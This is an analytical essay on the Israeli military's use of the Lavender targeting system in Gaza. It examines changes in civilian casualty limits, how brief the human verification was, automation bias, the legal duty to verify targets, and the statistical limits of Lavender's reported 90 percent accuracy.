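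*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. It also calls the early reports of checks lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". The study is a survey experiment with American military cadets and has no data on Israel, so the footnote rests entirely on the Washington Post investigation it cites. That investigation supports the claim about commanders, because it describes how the military relaxed a rule on corroboration. It gives much weaker support to the claim about the length of checks, because one of its own sources also described checking only that the target was male.

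### The order of 7 October

Sources told +972 Magazine that the army decides which homes staff may bomb by setting a collateral damage degree, the number of civilian deaths it allows in advance for a class of targets. One source explained that under a directive of "Collateral Damage 5", staff can act on every target whose file lists five or fewer expected civilian deaths. If a commander raises the degree to 20, staff can immediately act on targets with six to 20 expected deaths as well, without new intelligence.

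A security official who worked on earlier operations said the army approved strikes on a house marked degree 5 only if it knew a senior Hamas commander lived there. After 7 October, according to the officers, commanders let staff bomb militants of every rank at home. Commanders had previously accepted no civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant. They now accepted up to 15 for each one, according to one officer, or up to 20, according to another.

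The New York Times investigation of December 2024, which drew on many more interviewees, found much the same thing. According to Ynet's summary, a senior command issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October that let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of locations in Gaza, risking up to 20 civilians in each strike, where the earlier norm had been zero to five. GDN Online reports that the order allowed the military to attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. According to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk in a single day. Officers said the reason was that Israel faced an existential threat.

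The two investigations differ on what the number 20 meant. The Times describes it as the risk a mid-ranking officer could approve on his own, while +972 describes it as a fixed allowance for every junior militant, which staff applied without weighing each case. Officer A. said he needed no special permission, which fits both accounts. The military says it examines each target individually.

The timing suggests that commanders' rules mattered more than Lavender. The order came while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved adopting Lavender's lists without checking them. The air force struck targets faster in the first five days than at any later time for which the military has given figures. By the fourteenth day of bombing, authorities in Gaza had counted the bodies of 1,903 children. Lavender was already in use as an auxiliary tool, so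 it may have contributed to some of those deaths, but that approval came too late to explain most of them.

Strikes on senior commanders also suggest that the rules mattered more than the software, because Israel did not need a rating program to know who these men were. One source told +972 Magazine that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, who commanded Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade, on 17 October, although it knew only roughly where he was. Residents said the attack destroyed 16 to 18 houses. B. recalled a strike on a battalion commander that December that his team knew would kill more than 100 civilians. The figure of 300 needs more caution, because the Times's sources said the few most extreme approvals allowed about 100 civilian deaths. Another officer, D., thought these assassinations were "the core" of the permissive policy. If he is right, the public debate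 about Lavender has focused on a less important part of that policy.

### How strict the old rules were

Israel had once reacted very differently to a strike of this kind. In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's armed wing, and killed him along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. The strike caused a public uproar. When Hamas's leaders met in a house the next year, the army used a quarter-ton bomb because it feared killing the civilians in the building, and the leaders escaped.

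American practice in the war against Islamic State also looks strict by comparison. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. The allowance was typically zero for a strike on a low-level commander and would have been 30 for one on Osama bin Laden. The United States was fighting far from home and had not just lost 1,200 people in a day. Those circumstances may explain some of the difference, but not why Israel would accept as many as 20 civilian deaths to kill a foot soldier.

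But the limits in Israel's earlier wars may have been looser in practice than people now remember. Tal Mimran told the Washington Post, in the NZ Herald's version of the story, that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. Yet 606 Palestinians killed in that war, about a quarter of the civilian dead, were members of families whose homes Israel bombed. Failed warnings and bad estimates could explain some of the gap between the stated ratio and these deaths, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The change in October 2023 was therefore probably smaller than a jump from one permitted civilian death to 15 or 20 suggests. Israel was also bombing family homes on a large scale in 2014, five years before it set up the targets division.

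### High-rises and heavy bombs

Almost half of the early bombing had little to do with finding individual militants. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days were power targets, the category for high-rises and public buildings. It had struck nine power targets in eleven days of fighting in May 2021. On those figures, power targets account for about two-thirds of the increase in targets struck per day between the 2021 war and the first five days of this one.

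Part of the increase in power targets may come from staff applying the label more widely. All nine power targets in 2021 were high-rises, whereas in October 2023 the military counted 182 power targets in the Shuja'iyya neighbourhood and 312 in Al-Furqan, and spoke of neighbourhoods that served as "terror nests". Widening the label is still a choice about what to bomb. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, described that choice on the record, saying that every attack had a legitimate military target but that the air force had attacked whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

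The Gospel may well have suggested many of these buildings, but staff hardly needed it. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that "Hamas is everywhere in Gaza," and he thought anyone who wanted to turn a high-rise into a target could find a way.

A change in the rules on warnings made strikes on these targets much deadlier. Someone who had compiled such targets in the past said staff never worried about civilian deaths, because they assumed the army would empty the building first and nobody would be killed. Emptying a building took two to three hours, during which the army phoned residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left. Tishler confirmed that "roof knocking", a small first strike that warns residents to get out, no longer applied "where there is an enemy". Common Dreams, citing the Times, reports that the military largely stopped using warning shots.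 +972 found at least two cases in which Israel brought down a residential high-rise without warning. Files compiled on the assumption that the building would be empty were useless as a guide to civilian deaths in those strikes, however good the software that picked the building.

The army also chose which bombs to use. +972 cites a December 2023 CNN report that American intelligence estimated about 45 percent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel used in Gaza were unguided. The other 55 percent is a slimmer share than the "clear majority" of guided munitions the military later claimed, though the share may have risen by then. C., one of the three officers who described the use of unguided bombs on junior operatives, said this meant "literally destroying the whole house on top of its occupants". Common Dreams adds that the Times found frequent use of 1,000- and 2,000-pound bombs.

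The choice of weapon also affected how many men the army could attack. If every junior suspect had required a scarce guided bomb, someone would have had to decide which men on Lavender's list were worth one. With cheap bombs, staff could work through the list without making that choice. Using cheap bombs probably did as much as lowering the rating threshold to make mass strikes possible, and it required no new technology.

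### The strike rate over the first year

Israel hit roughly 100 to 190 targets a day in its four main Gaza campaigns between 2008 and 2021. The rate stayed in that range in 2021, although a Unit 8200 commander later said that data science had helped to hit 450 of that war's 1,500 targets. Software therefore seems mostly to have replaced other ways of finding targets in that war, though it may also have delayed the point at which the air force ran out of targets.

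The military's later totals show how the rate changed during the war that began in October 2023. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) gives the total for 10 November, and Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024) gives the total for February. The IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024) and *Operational Targets* (2024) give the last two. The daily rates are based on the differences between successive totals.

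| Period | Days | Targets in Gaza | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 October 2023 | 5 | 2,687 | 537 |
| 12 October–10 November 2023 | 30 | about 12,300 | 410 |
| 11 November 2023–19 February 2024 | 101 | about 14,000 | 139 |
| 20 February–2 April 2024 | 43 | about 3,000 | 70 |
| 3 April–25 September 2024 | 176 | about 8,300 | 47 |

By the winter, the air force was striking at about the same rate as in 2021, and by spring at half that. The military still had the software, and in March 2024 it was using far more commercial AI than before the attack. Other changes could have lowered the rate, including a week-long truce in November, the destruction of much of Gaza, and ground troops taking over much of the fighting. Having the software did not keep the rate high, but it may still have affected the early rate.

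These counts are also rough. Breaking Defense notes that the military does not define a "target" and that its February figures leave out artillery. The November total may include targets that ground or naval forces hit, while the later ones cover only strikes from the air. If so, the drop after 10 November was less steep than the table suggests. *One year of war in numbers* (2024), by ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts worldwide, lists 10,728 Israeli air strikes, shellings and explosions in Gaza over a year in which the military claimed about 40,300 targets. One ACLED event therefore seems to cover several of the military's targets, even though ACLED also counts shelling. If the military counted its attacks in smaller units in 2023 than in 2012, that would explain some of the apparent jump between those wars.

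Ground fighting could also have inflated the 2023 rate, since troops under fire call in strikes that don't come from a target bank. The air force counted 7,000 such strikes in Gaza by February. They can't all have fallen in the first 35 days, because the ground invasion began only on 27 October. But even subtracting all of them from that period's total would leave 8,000 targets, or about 229 a day, which is more than in any of the earlier campaigns. The early jump is therefore real unless the military drastically changed what it counted as a target.

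It is harder to say how much of this came from the software. In November 2023 the military announced that The Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, which must have been nearly everything it had hit by then. In April 2024 it said its intelligence target centre had marked more than 3,600 targets during the war, on top of those marked before. If that is all the centre produced, it comes to about 20 a day, equal to a ninth of the number of targets struck from the air. Ynet had reported 150 a day. The April figure probably counts something narrower, but the military did not explain it. Breaking Defense attributes the large number of early targets to new technology, including AI, as well as to strike cells at the southern command and close coordination with ground forces.

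### When the limit moved

According to B., his team used the same software while the limit on civilian deaths changed. In the first week, the limit for a junior suspect was 15, though he says staff hardly counted. It then fell to five, and his team found it much harder to attack. Commanders later raised the limit again.

A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Staff can bomb it as soon as the man comes home if the limit is 15 civilian deaths, but not if it is five, even if Lavender gives him the highest possible rating. Most militants live with their families, so a small change in the limit could determine whether a large share of the people on the list can be bombed at home.

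The Times also found that the limit changed. According to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, from November 2023 the military halved the number of civilians that officers could put at risk for low-level targets, though the new limit was still looser than the pre-war rules. B. described an earlier and steeper drop, so the two accounts probably refer to different changes or different units. Neither includes a count of strikes before and after the change. The national rate fell after the first five days, but nobody outside the military can tell how much of that was due to a lower limit.

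A limit on civilian deaths also depends on the estimate that staff compare it with. The New York Times's sources described a crude statistical model of how many civilians were present. If such a model finds four people in a house where 12 are sleeping, the strike can go ahead under a limit of five. Commanders chose the limit and chose to trust the model, but the error would come from the software. The Times used data from Airwars, a London-based conflict monitor, on 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Nobody can tell from those deaths alone whether officers expected 15, expected four or never made an estimate.

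The end of the mass strikes on junior men may show the importance of rules, depending on why the army stopped them. If it stopped to save bombs or because of American pressure, people changed the policy while the software kept running. But if it stopped because destruction and displacement had made its address data unreliable, the policy had depended on the software's data.

### Could the army have done it by hand?

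The need to find targets is the best argument against the view that only rules mattered. Commanders can quickly declare 30,000 men to be targets, but someone still has to identify and locate each of them. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army concluded it had to rely on automation because the list had tens of thousands of names. B. called the ability to attack junior operatives automatically "the Holy Grail".

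NPR reported that before AI, each target took at least 60 officer-days of work. At that pace, 300 soldiers would have needed about 20 years to produce 37,000 files. A file on a foot soldier presumably takes less work than average, but even at a tenth of the effort, the files would have taken two years. It would be even harder to track thousands of phones at once by hand and notice when each man got home. Without the software, the army could not have attacked junior militants in their homes on anything like the scale the officers describe.

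Without the software, the death toll might not have been lower. Officers under the same orders could have bombed a man's last known address at night and hoped he was there, struck more high-rises, or shelled whole streets. Twentieth-century air forces destroyed cities without identifying the individuals in them. The software made it possible to target tens of thousands of named men in their homes, but nobody can say with confidence what such angry commanders would have done without it.

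Automation may also have encouraged the looser civilian limits, as some of the Washington Post's sources argued. Commanders who knew that a machine could supply thousands of low-level targets had more reason to write rules for bombing them. Israel's generals had been praising their target machine for years, so this is a plausible part of the background to the order of 7 October. But there is no direct evidence for it, and an army that believed the country's existence was at stake may not have thought much about software in the first few hours.

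Even perfect records would not allow the deaths to be divided neatly between the software and the commanders' rules, because their effects multiply. Suppose an army can find the homes of 1,000 militants without software and 10,000 with it, and that a limit of five civilians lets it bomb a fifth of those homes, while a limit of 20 lets it bomb four-fifths. With no software and the strict limit, it can bomb 200 homes. Software alone raises that to 2,000, the looser limit alone raises it to 800, and the two together raise it to 8,000. Of the 7,800 additional homes, the army could bomb 1,800 with the software alone, 600 with the looser limit alone, and 5,400 only with both.

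The commanders' rules look more important than the software for the campaign as a whole, though it makes little sense to ask which mattered more in the strikes on junior militants at home. The rules changed before the army adopted Lavender's lists. They also governed the power targets, the warnings, the bombs and the assassinations of senior commanders, most of which the army could have managed without AI. Commanders stopped the mass strikes on junior men while they still had the software.

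## How much a human check could catch

Commanders also decided how much checking each name received. Officers describe a check of about 20 seconds for a junior suspect, while the military describes an independent examination. The difference matters only if a longer check would have caught more mistakes. To catch them, a reviewer needs enough time, information that did not come from the machine, the authority to refuse a target, and no reason to fear using that authority. An analyst who has a whole afternoon but only the machine's own rating to read will probably agree with it.

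Time was probably the easiest of the four for the army to supply, so a shortage of it is a poor explanation for a 20-second check. An officer can listen to a voice in 20 seconds, but with 20 minutes he could read the man's file, see how old the intelligence was and look for signs that someone else was using the phone. At that pace, checking the 37,000 names on Lavender's list at its peak would have taken about 12,300 hours, which is five days' work for the 300 soldiers who ran the target factory, or seven weeks' for 30 of them. They had other work to do, and the list kept changing, but the army needed to check a man only before it bombed him, not as soon as Lavender marked him.

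### What a voice can rule out

The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman's voice on the phone told the officer that something was wrong. A man's voice told him almost nothing, because a civilian man marked in error passes the test as easily as a militant does:

P(male voice | militant) ÷ P(male voice | civilian man) = 1

A ratio of one means the evidence does not change the odds. If Lavender's rating put the odds at nine to one that a man was a militant rather than a civilian, they were still nine to one after the officer had listened to him.

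The check can catch an error only when the person heard on the line is a woman. Suppose that 100 names in a batch of 1,000 are wrong. If half were women, the check would remove 50. But Lavender searched for people who resembled known militants, who were men, so the people it marked by mistake were probably mostly men too. If only ten of the 100 were women, 90 wrongly marked men would get through.

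B. said that most of the errors came from phones that suspects had passed to other men. Listening for a male voice would not catch any of these errors. Comparing the voice with an earlier recording of the suspect could have caught many of them, but it would not have shown whether the suspect was a militant.

### A second source

A reviewer can find that kind of mistake only with evidence that could have been different if the man were a civilian. Before the war, the rule required two pieces of such evidence from human sources. The military later cut the requirement to one, and some soldiers used none.

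As an example with invented numbers, suppose Lavender marks 1,000 men, of whom 900 are militants and 100 are civilians. An independent source, such as an informant, confirms 80 percent of the militants and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the civilians.

| Check | Militants who remain on the list | Civilians who remain on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Male voice only | 900 | 100 |
| One independent source | 720 | 10 |
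| Two independent sources | 576 | 1 |

The two-source rule keeps 99 of the 100 civilians off the list, but it also removes more than a third of the militants. A commander who wants more targets will notice the lost militants much sooner than the protected civilians. Dropping one source adds 144 militants and nine civilians to the list, or one civilian for every 16 militants. Dropping the other as well adds a further 180 militants and 90 civilians, or one civilian for every two militants. The first relaxation may look like a reasonable wartime risk, and it may make the second easier to order, even though the second adds ten times as many civilians. The table counts only the people on the list, not the others in their houses.

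All of this depends on the sources being independent. If Lavender has already raised the man's rating because he belongs to a WhatsApp group, a second report that says only that he belongs to it adds nothing. Commanders who could not tell human reports from AI ones, as the Washington Post's sources described, would have found it hard to notice the repetition.

Facial recognition could in principle help show whether the man with the phone was the man in the file. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, argues that it can make identification more accurate, but only in the right conditions. Dust, bad light and faces turned away from the camera reduce its accuracy. She cites a 2018 report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch that put the average false recognition rate in British police use at 95 percent. Facial recognition would also be of little use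 against a man who was already indoors, and a correct match would confirm a man's identity without showing that he was a fighter.

### Refusing a target

Reviewers were formally allowed to refuse, and Tal Mimran says they sometimes do. B. could stop a strike if he heard a woman's voice. It is less clear whether he could have stopped one because the evidence in a man's file looked weak, since the procedure he describes did not require him to read the file. If a woman's voice was his only ground for refusal, he had very little authority to stop strikes based on other mistakes.

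None of the officers' accounts in the published reporting describes a punishment for rejecting a name, but there is indirect evidence of a penalty. B.'s superiors shouted for more targets, and before the war, analysts reportedly lost standing for spending time on validation. Rejecting a name immediately lowered the day's count, while a wrong approval had no visible consequence for the reviewer because the army had reportedly abolished damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. The lack of assessments also kept reviewers from learning which of their approvals were wrong, so they could do the job for months without getting better at it.

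### Ten lawyers and 3,600 targets

Lawyers are the only reviewers whose workload outsiders have tried to estimate in any detail. Christopher Elliott's estimate in Opinio Juris assumed 36 targets an hour and ten lawyers on duty at a time. If every target gets one review by one lawyer, then:

minutes per target = 60 × lawyers on duty ÷ targets per hour

This gives 600 ÷ 36, or about 17 minutes, but the result depends heavily on two uncertain numbers.

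| Lawyers on duty | 3,600 targets in 100 hours | 2,687 targets in five days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 25 | 42 minutes | 67 minutes |

The bottom row assumes that all 50 of the lawyers in Mimran's estimate were available, worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing else. The military's two target counts cannot be totals of the same thing, because the total number of targets struck cannot fall from 3,600 at hour 100 to 2,687 at hour 120. The military may have counted separate aiming points in one case and whole sites in the other, but it has not explained the difference.

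Cox objected that not every strike needs a lawyer. If only half of the files went to one, the times in the table would double, and the most generous estimate would rise above two hours. Elliott's argument makes a leisurely review of every target very unlikely, but it does not show that the review was reckless, because a lawyer can do useful work on a simple file in half an hour.

Lawyers were also badly placed to catch Lavender's mistakes. If a man is listed as a member of Hamas's armed wing, a lawyer can ask what the evidence is, whether the expected civilian deaths are excessive and whether the strike could wait. But he usually can't discover that the phone belongs to the man's brother unless an analyst has recorded some reason for doubt. Elliott cited Todd Huntley, another experienced American military lawyer, who argued that a legal adviser must attend the planning meetings and sit on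 the operations floor, because he can't understand a strike well enough if he arrives moments before it. Cox said that, at best, commanders he had trained would bring their concerns to him. Huntley's arrangement would give a lawyer more chance to hear an analyst's doubts, while Cox's depends on the commander noticing a problem and wanting to raise it, which is hard to expect when he has just been told to find more targets.

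Cox also quoted American rules from 2012, since replaced, for estimating civilian harm in a hurry. The rules described the shortened method as "a degraded mode" that carried more risk. Under them, someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and the estimate should be recorded for later review. Israel has its own rules, but the American ones show that an army can shorten a check without dropping it altogether.

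### What the experiments found

Even a reviewer with time and good information may defer to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Andersin cites research that found this bias increases when people have to decide quickly. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more errors of this kind when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits B.'s account, in which staff stopped checking properly once a sample had convinced them that Lavender was usually right.

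There is little experimental evidence on soldiers. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022 in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. Over-reliance on AI varied with people's knowledge of it in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. Participants were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

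In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at West Point. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

Each participant decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds. They answered and, in most rounds, then received advice from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

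In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0 percent. Cadets did so in 20 of 516, or 3.9 percent. These percentages understate how often people followed bad advice, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. A regression by Kahn and colleagues on only the rounds in which the AI was wrong predicts that the public would follow the bad advice 18.2 percent of the time (95% confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and cadets 8.3 percent (4.4 to 12.1). The regression adjusts for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and accuracy in practice, and it estimates that the cadets' odds of following bad advice were about 60 percent lower than the public's.

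The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The gap in bias between the two groups remained after adjustment for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

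Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high. They say they counted cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their count of 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets had an AI adviser at all. The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept their answer.

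People sometimes reject a correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. A human check protects civilians only if the person is more likely than the machine to be right when they disagree.

### From the survey to the target room

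If reviewers in Gaza had done as well as the cadets, they would have accepted about one in 12 of Lavender's wrong names. At the officers' 10 percent error rate, that would be roughly 300 of the 3,700 wrong names on the list at its peak. But the cadets had most of what B. lacked. They could see the aircraft, and in the easier rounds the picture contained enough information to get the answer right. They also committed to an answer before hearing the machine's, whereas B. saw a name only because Lavender had already marked it. A test closer to his procedure would have given the cadets the machine's answer first and asked them to confirm only that the object had wings.

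Nobody shouted at the cadets to find more enemy aircraft, either. They faced no penalty for rejecting the advice, and they earned a small course bonus for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. They did ten rounds in about 12 minutes, while the analysts checked dozens of names a day for weeks after an attack that had killed people they knew. But real analysts have training and colleagues, and know that a mistake will kill someone, so they may be more careful than students identifying aircraft. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most.

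It does suggest that training can help people resist bad advice, though the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, which is reasonable if the testing claim is true. In Gaza, the claim was that a sample of several hundred names had produced good results, and a well-trained officer might have trusted the system more for the same reason.

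Kahn and colleagues accept that an army can also go wrong by ordering its staff to trust software more than it deserves. They attribute that error to a decision by senior leaders, not to the operator's automation bias. B.'s account is closer to this, since he did not reject good evidence in favor of Lavender's output. Under the procedure, a male voice was enough to approve a target, and an officer with no automation bias would have approved the same men if he had followed it.

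### Everything feasible

Attackers have a legal duty to verify their targets, whatever software they use. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, quotes Article 57 of the 1977 treaty, which requires states to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. No rule sets a minimum time or number of sources for verification.

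Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender is not one, because a person separately decides whether to strike. It objects to the ranking of Gaza's population as potential targets, and cites the rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. That rule cannot require certainty, or hardly any strike would be lawful. But a likelihood rating always leaves some doubt, and a reviewer who does nothing to reduce that doubt has not meaningfully applied the rule.

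Vague standards can also shift with use. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock describes "feasible precautions" as one of several open standards that gain their meaning through interpretation, and says AI can shape how commanders use their discretion. If armies get used to approving a target every few minutes, an hour of checking may start to look unreasonable, even though nobody has changed the law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), however, argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse missing precautions.

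In a 2026 conference paper, *Automating civilian harm*, Woodcock and Rainer Rehak argue that Lavender automated civilian harm and that Israel's use of it violated basic principles of humanitarian law. "Automating" is a fair word for the process B. describes, in which the human reviewer added nothing to the system's identification of militants. It fits less well if, as the military says, other staff examined the file before or after him. Legal analysis can't settle which account is correct without the army's records.

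Cox disagrees about what the law requires. He argues that a strike is not unlawful just because it lacked a legal review or a formal estimate of civilian harm. The estimate's main purpose, he says, is to identify which commander has the authority to approve the strike. The attacker must still assess the likely harm, even without a formal estimate. The Israeli military says that a member of an armed group is a lawful target.

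Cox is right that the law requires judgement rather than paperwork, but his argument excuses only the absence of a lawyer or a form. Article 57 would still require someone to verify the target. A few seconds may be all that is feasible when a fighter is firing at troops, but there is usually more time to check a man asleep at home, who will probably be there again the next day. The officer who defended the short check said that wartime leaves no time to vet every target carefully, and that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. An army may take scarce time and manpower into account, but it would have to show that it could not spare even 20 minutes before bombing a family's home. If B.'s check was the only one a man received, it is very hard to see how it met the duty to verify.

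## What 90 percent accuracy means when the threshold moves

According to +972 Magazine, officers stopped checking junior suspects properly because Lavender had passed a test. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas.

Testing a random sample was sensible, and several hundred names are enough to learn something, but the exact sample size, the rating threshold in force that day and the checkers' rules are not public. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) criticizes debates about military AI for neglecting a method that safety-critical industries traditionally use, which is to judge a system against a narrow claim that could turn out to be false. For Lavender, such a claim might be that nine in ten of the people it rated above 80 on 20 October belonged to the armed wing of Hamas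 or Islamic Jihad, which specifies the threshold, date and definition that "90 percent accurate" leaves out.

### What the sample supports

If a share p of a random sample of n names is right, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Sampling error is a minor concern. Assuming a sample of 300 names, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true figure for that day's list was probably between 87 and 93 percent. With 500 names, the margin would be 2.6 points.

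A bigger worry is that the formula assumes the checkers were always right. They had to judge from intelligence, and B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so for many names they probably had little to go on except the data Lavender had already used. Suppose the checkers recognised every real member but also passed half of the non-members. The 10 percent they rejected would then be only half of the errors, and the true accuracy would be 80 percent. They could also have rejected real members for lack of evidence.

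+972 writes that the results "had reached" 90 percent, and elsewhere mentions "internal checks" in the plural, so there may have been earlier tests with worse results. If the army kept testing Lavender until it passed, the last result probably overstates its accuracy a little.

### Below the old cut-off

Everyone in the sample had a rating above that day's threshold, so the test didn't measure accuracy among people below it. When officers lower the threshold, they add some of those people to the list. If the ratings work at all, the people added are less likely to be militants than the people already on the list.

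A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90 percent of whom were militants. Officers who want more targets then lower the threshold, adding 17,000 people, of whom only 60 percent are militants.

| Group | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 | 90% |
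| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 10,200 | 6,800 | 60% |
| Full list | 37,000 | 28,200 | 8,800 | 76% |

Anyone who applied the 90 percent figure to the full list would expect 3,700 wrong names and miss another 5,100. The number of people wrongly marked has more than quadrupled, although the list has not quite doubled.

The 60 percent figure is invented. The full list would contain 5,400 wrong names if 80 percent of the added people were militants, and 12,200 if 40 percent were. The figure of 3,700 is right only if the added people were as likely to be militants as the original 20,000. In that case, people rated just above the old cut-off were no more likely to be militants than people rated below it.

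The 76 percent is the average for the whole list. In this example, two in five of the men added by lowering the threshold are not militants, so an officer who has just lowered it should not rely on the 76 percent either.

The 90 percent figure could also be too low for some days. If staff drew their sample when the list was near its longest, the figure already covers people with low ratings, and Lavender would have been more accurate on days with a higher threshold. No source says when the list was longest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian practices, treats "a 10% identification error margin" as one of the features that make Lavender dangerous. But the error rate depends on who is on the list, which officers could change whenever they liked.

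The army could have rechecked the accuracy with little work by taking a new sample each time it moved the threshold, but the officers describe no such test. At 20 minutes a name, checking 300 people takes 100 hours, or about 13 eight-hour shifts. Sampling only the newly added names would have been better still, because the army had not tested the accuracy of those.

### A check against the size of Hamas

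The size of the full list is another reason to doubt that the 90 percent rate applied to all of it. At that rate, the 37,000 names would include 33,300 militants, more than the 30,000 members Israel thinks Hamas has in Gaza. Airwars gives a higher estimate of 35,000 fighters, but even then Lavender would have identified 95 percent of a secretive force, which would be astonishing.

If it found 80 percent of them instead, 28,000 names were right and 9,000 were wrong, for a precision of about 76 percent. The match with the example above is a coincidence. This estimate is rough because it leaves out Islamic Jihad's fighters. The list may also have reached 37,000 when the army was counting police officers as operatives. In that case, 90 percent of the names could have been "right", but only under that broader definition of an operative.

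### Affiliation and combat

+972 describes the result in two ways. It first says that Lavender was 90 percent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and later that the other 10 percent were not members of Hamas's military wing at all. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a civilian employee of its government could count as a correct identification under the first description but an error under the second.

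One of the officers asked whether someone who draws no salary from Hamas "but helps them with all sorts of things" is an operative, and whether someone who has left still counts. The accuracy figure depends on whom the checkers counted as operatives. Suppose they confirmed 270 of 300 people, but 30 of the 270 were police officers, civil defence workers or former members with no part in the fighting. Lavender would be 90 percent accurate at identifying people affiliated with Hamas and 80 percent accurate at identifying fighters.

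Human Rights Watch reports that in the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as "terrorist groups" and detained people merely for belonging to or identifying with them. This is a reason to expect that Lavender's checkers also used a broad definition, though there is no evidence that they used this one. Because the military applies the word so loosely in the West Bank, it should have to explain what definition the checkers used.

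One outside account, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), describes Lavender as ranking people by the likelihood that they "pose a threat", but the reported test did not measure that. B. said the police and civil defence staff whom Lavender flagged "don't really endanger soldiers".

### Mistakes outside the test

*Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts the errors in American counterterrorism strikes into five kinds: misidentifying the target, failing to detect civilians, secondary explosions, civilians arriving after the weapon is released, and mistakes in assessing proportionality. The Lavender sample measured the first kind, and probably only part of it.

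If a militant gives his phone to his brother, the militant's name on the list is still correct, and an analyst checking the name will mark it as a success. When B. said that passed-on phones caused most of Lavender's mistakes, he may have meant that these mistakes made up most of the 10 percent or that they were additional to it. If they were additional, strikes hit the wrong man more often than the sample could show.

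The sample also could not show whether a man was at home when the bomb fell. Green Social Thought, which republished the +972 investigation, includes an officer's account of a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family to another house. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. Another source said this had happened to him "many times", and three of the officers said they had witnessed such a strike. One of them said that staff sometimes checked the location again before the strike and sometimes accepted that the man had been there "in the last few hours".

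The software's count of civilians also had errors, which would happen even if Lavender were right about every man on its list. One officer said that the count sometimes included fractions of a person, and that his team once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

After assassinations in earlier wars, intelligence staff had listened to bereaved relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. The army made no such checks after strikes on junior targets, so it had no routine way to find out whether the 90 percent accuracy measured in its sample still applied.

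### How often people are wrong

A 10 percent error rate for a list of people to kill has to be compared with how often human analysts would have been wrong about the same men. Lavender was an improvement if their error rate would have been 30 percent, but it made five times as many mistakes if theirs would have been 2 percent. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts choosing targets by hand, so the best evidence comes from American wars.

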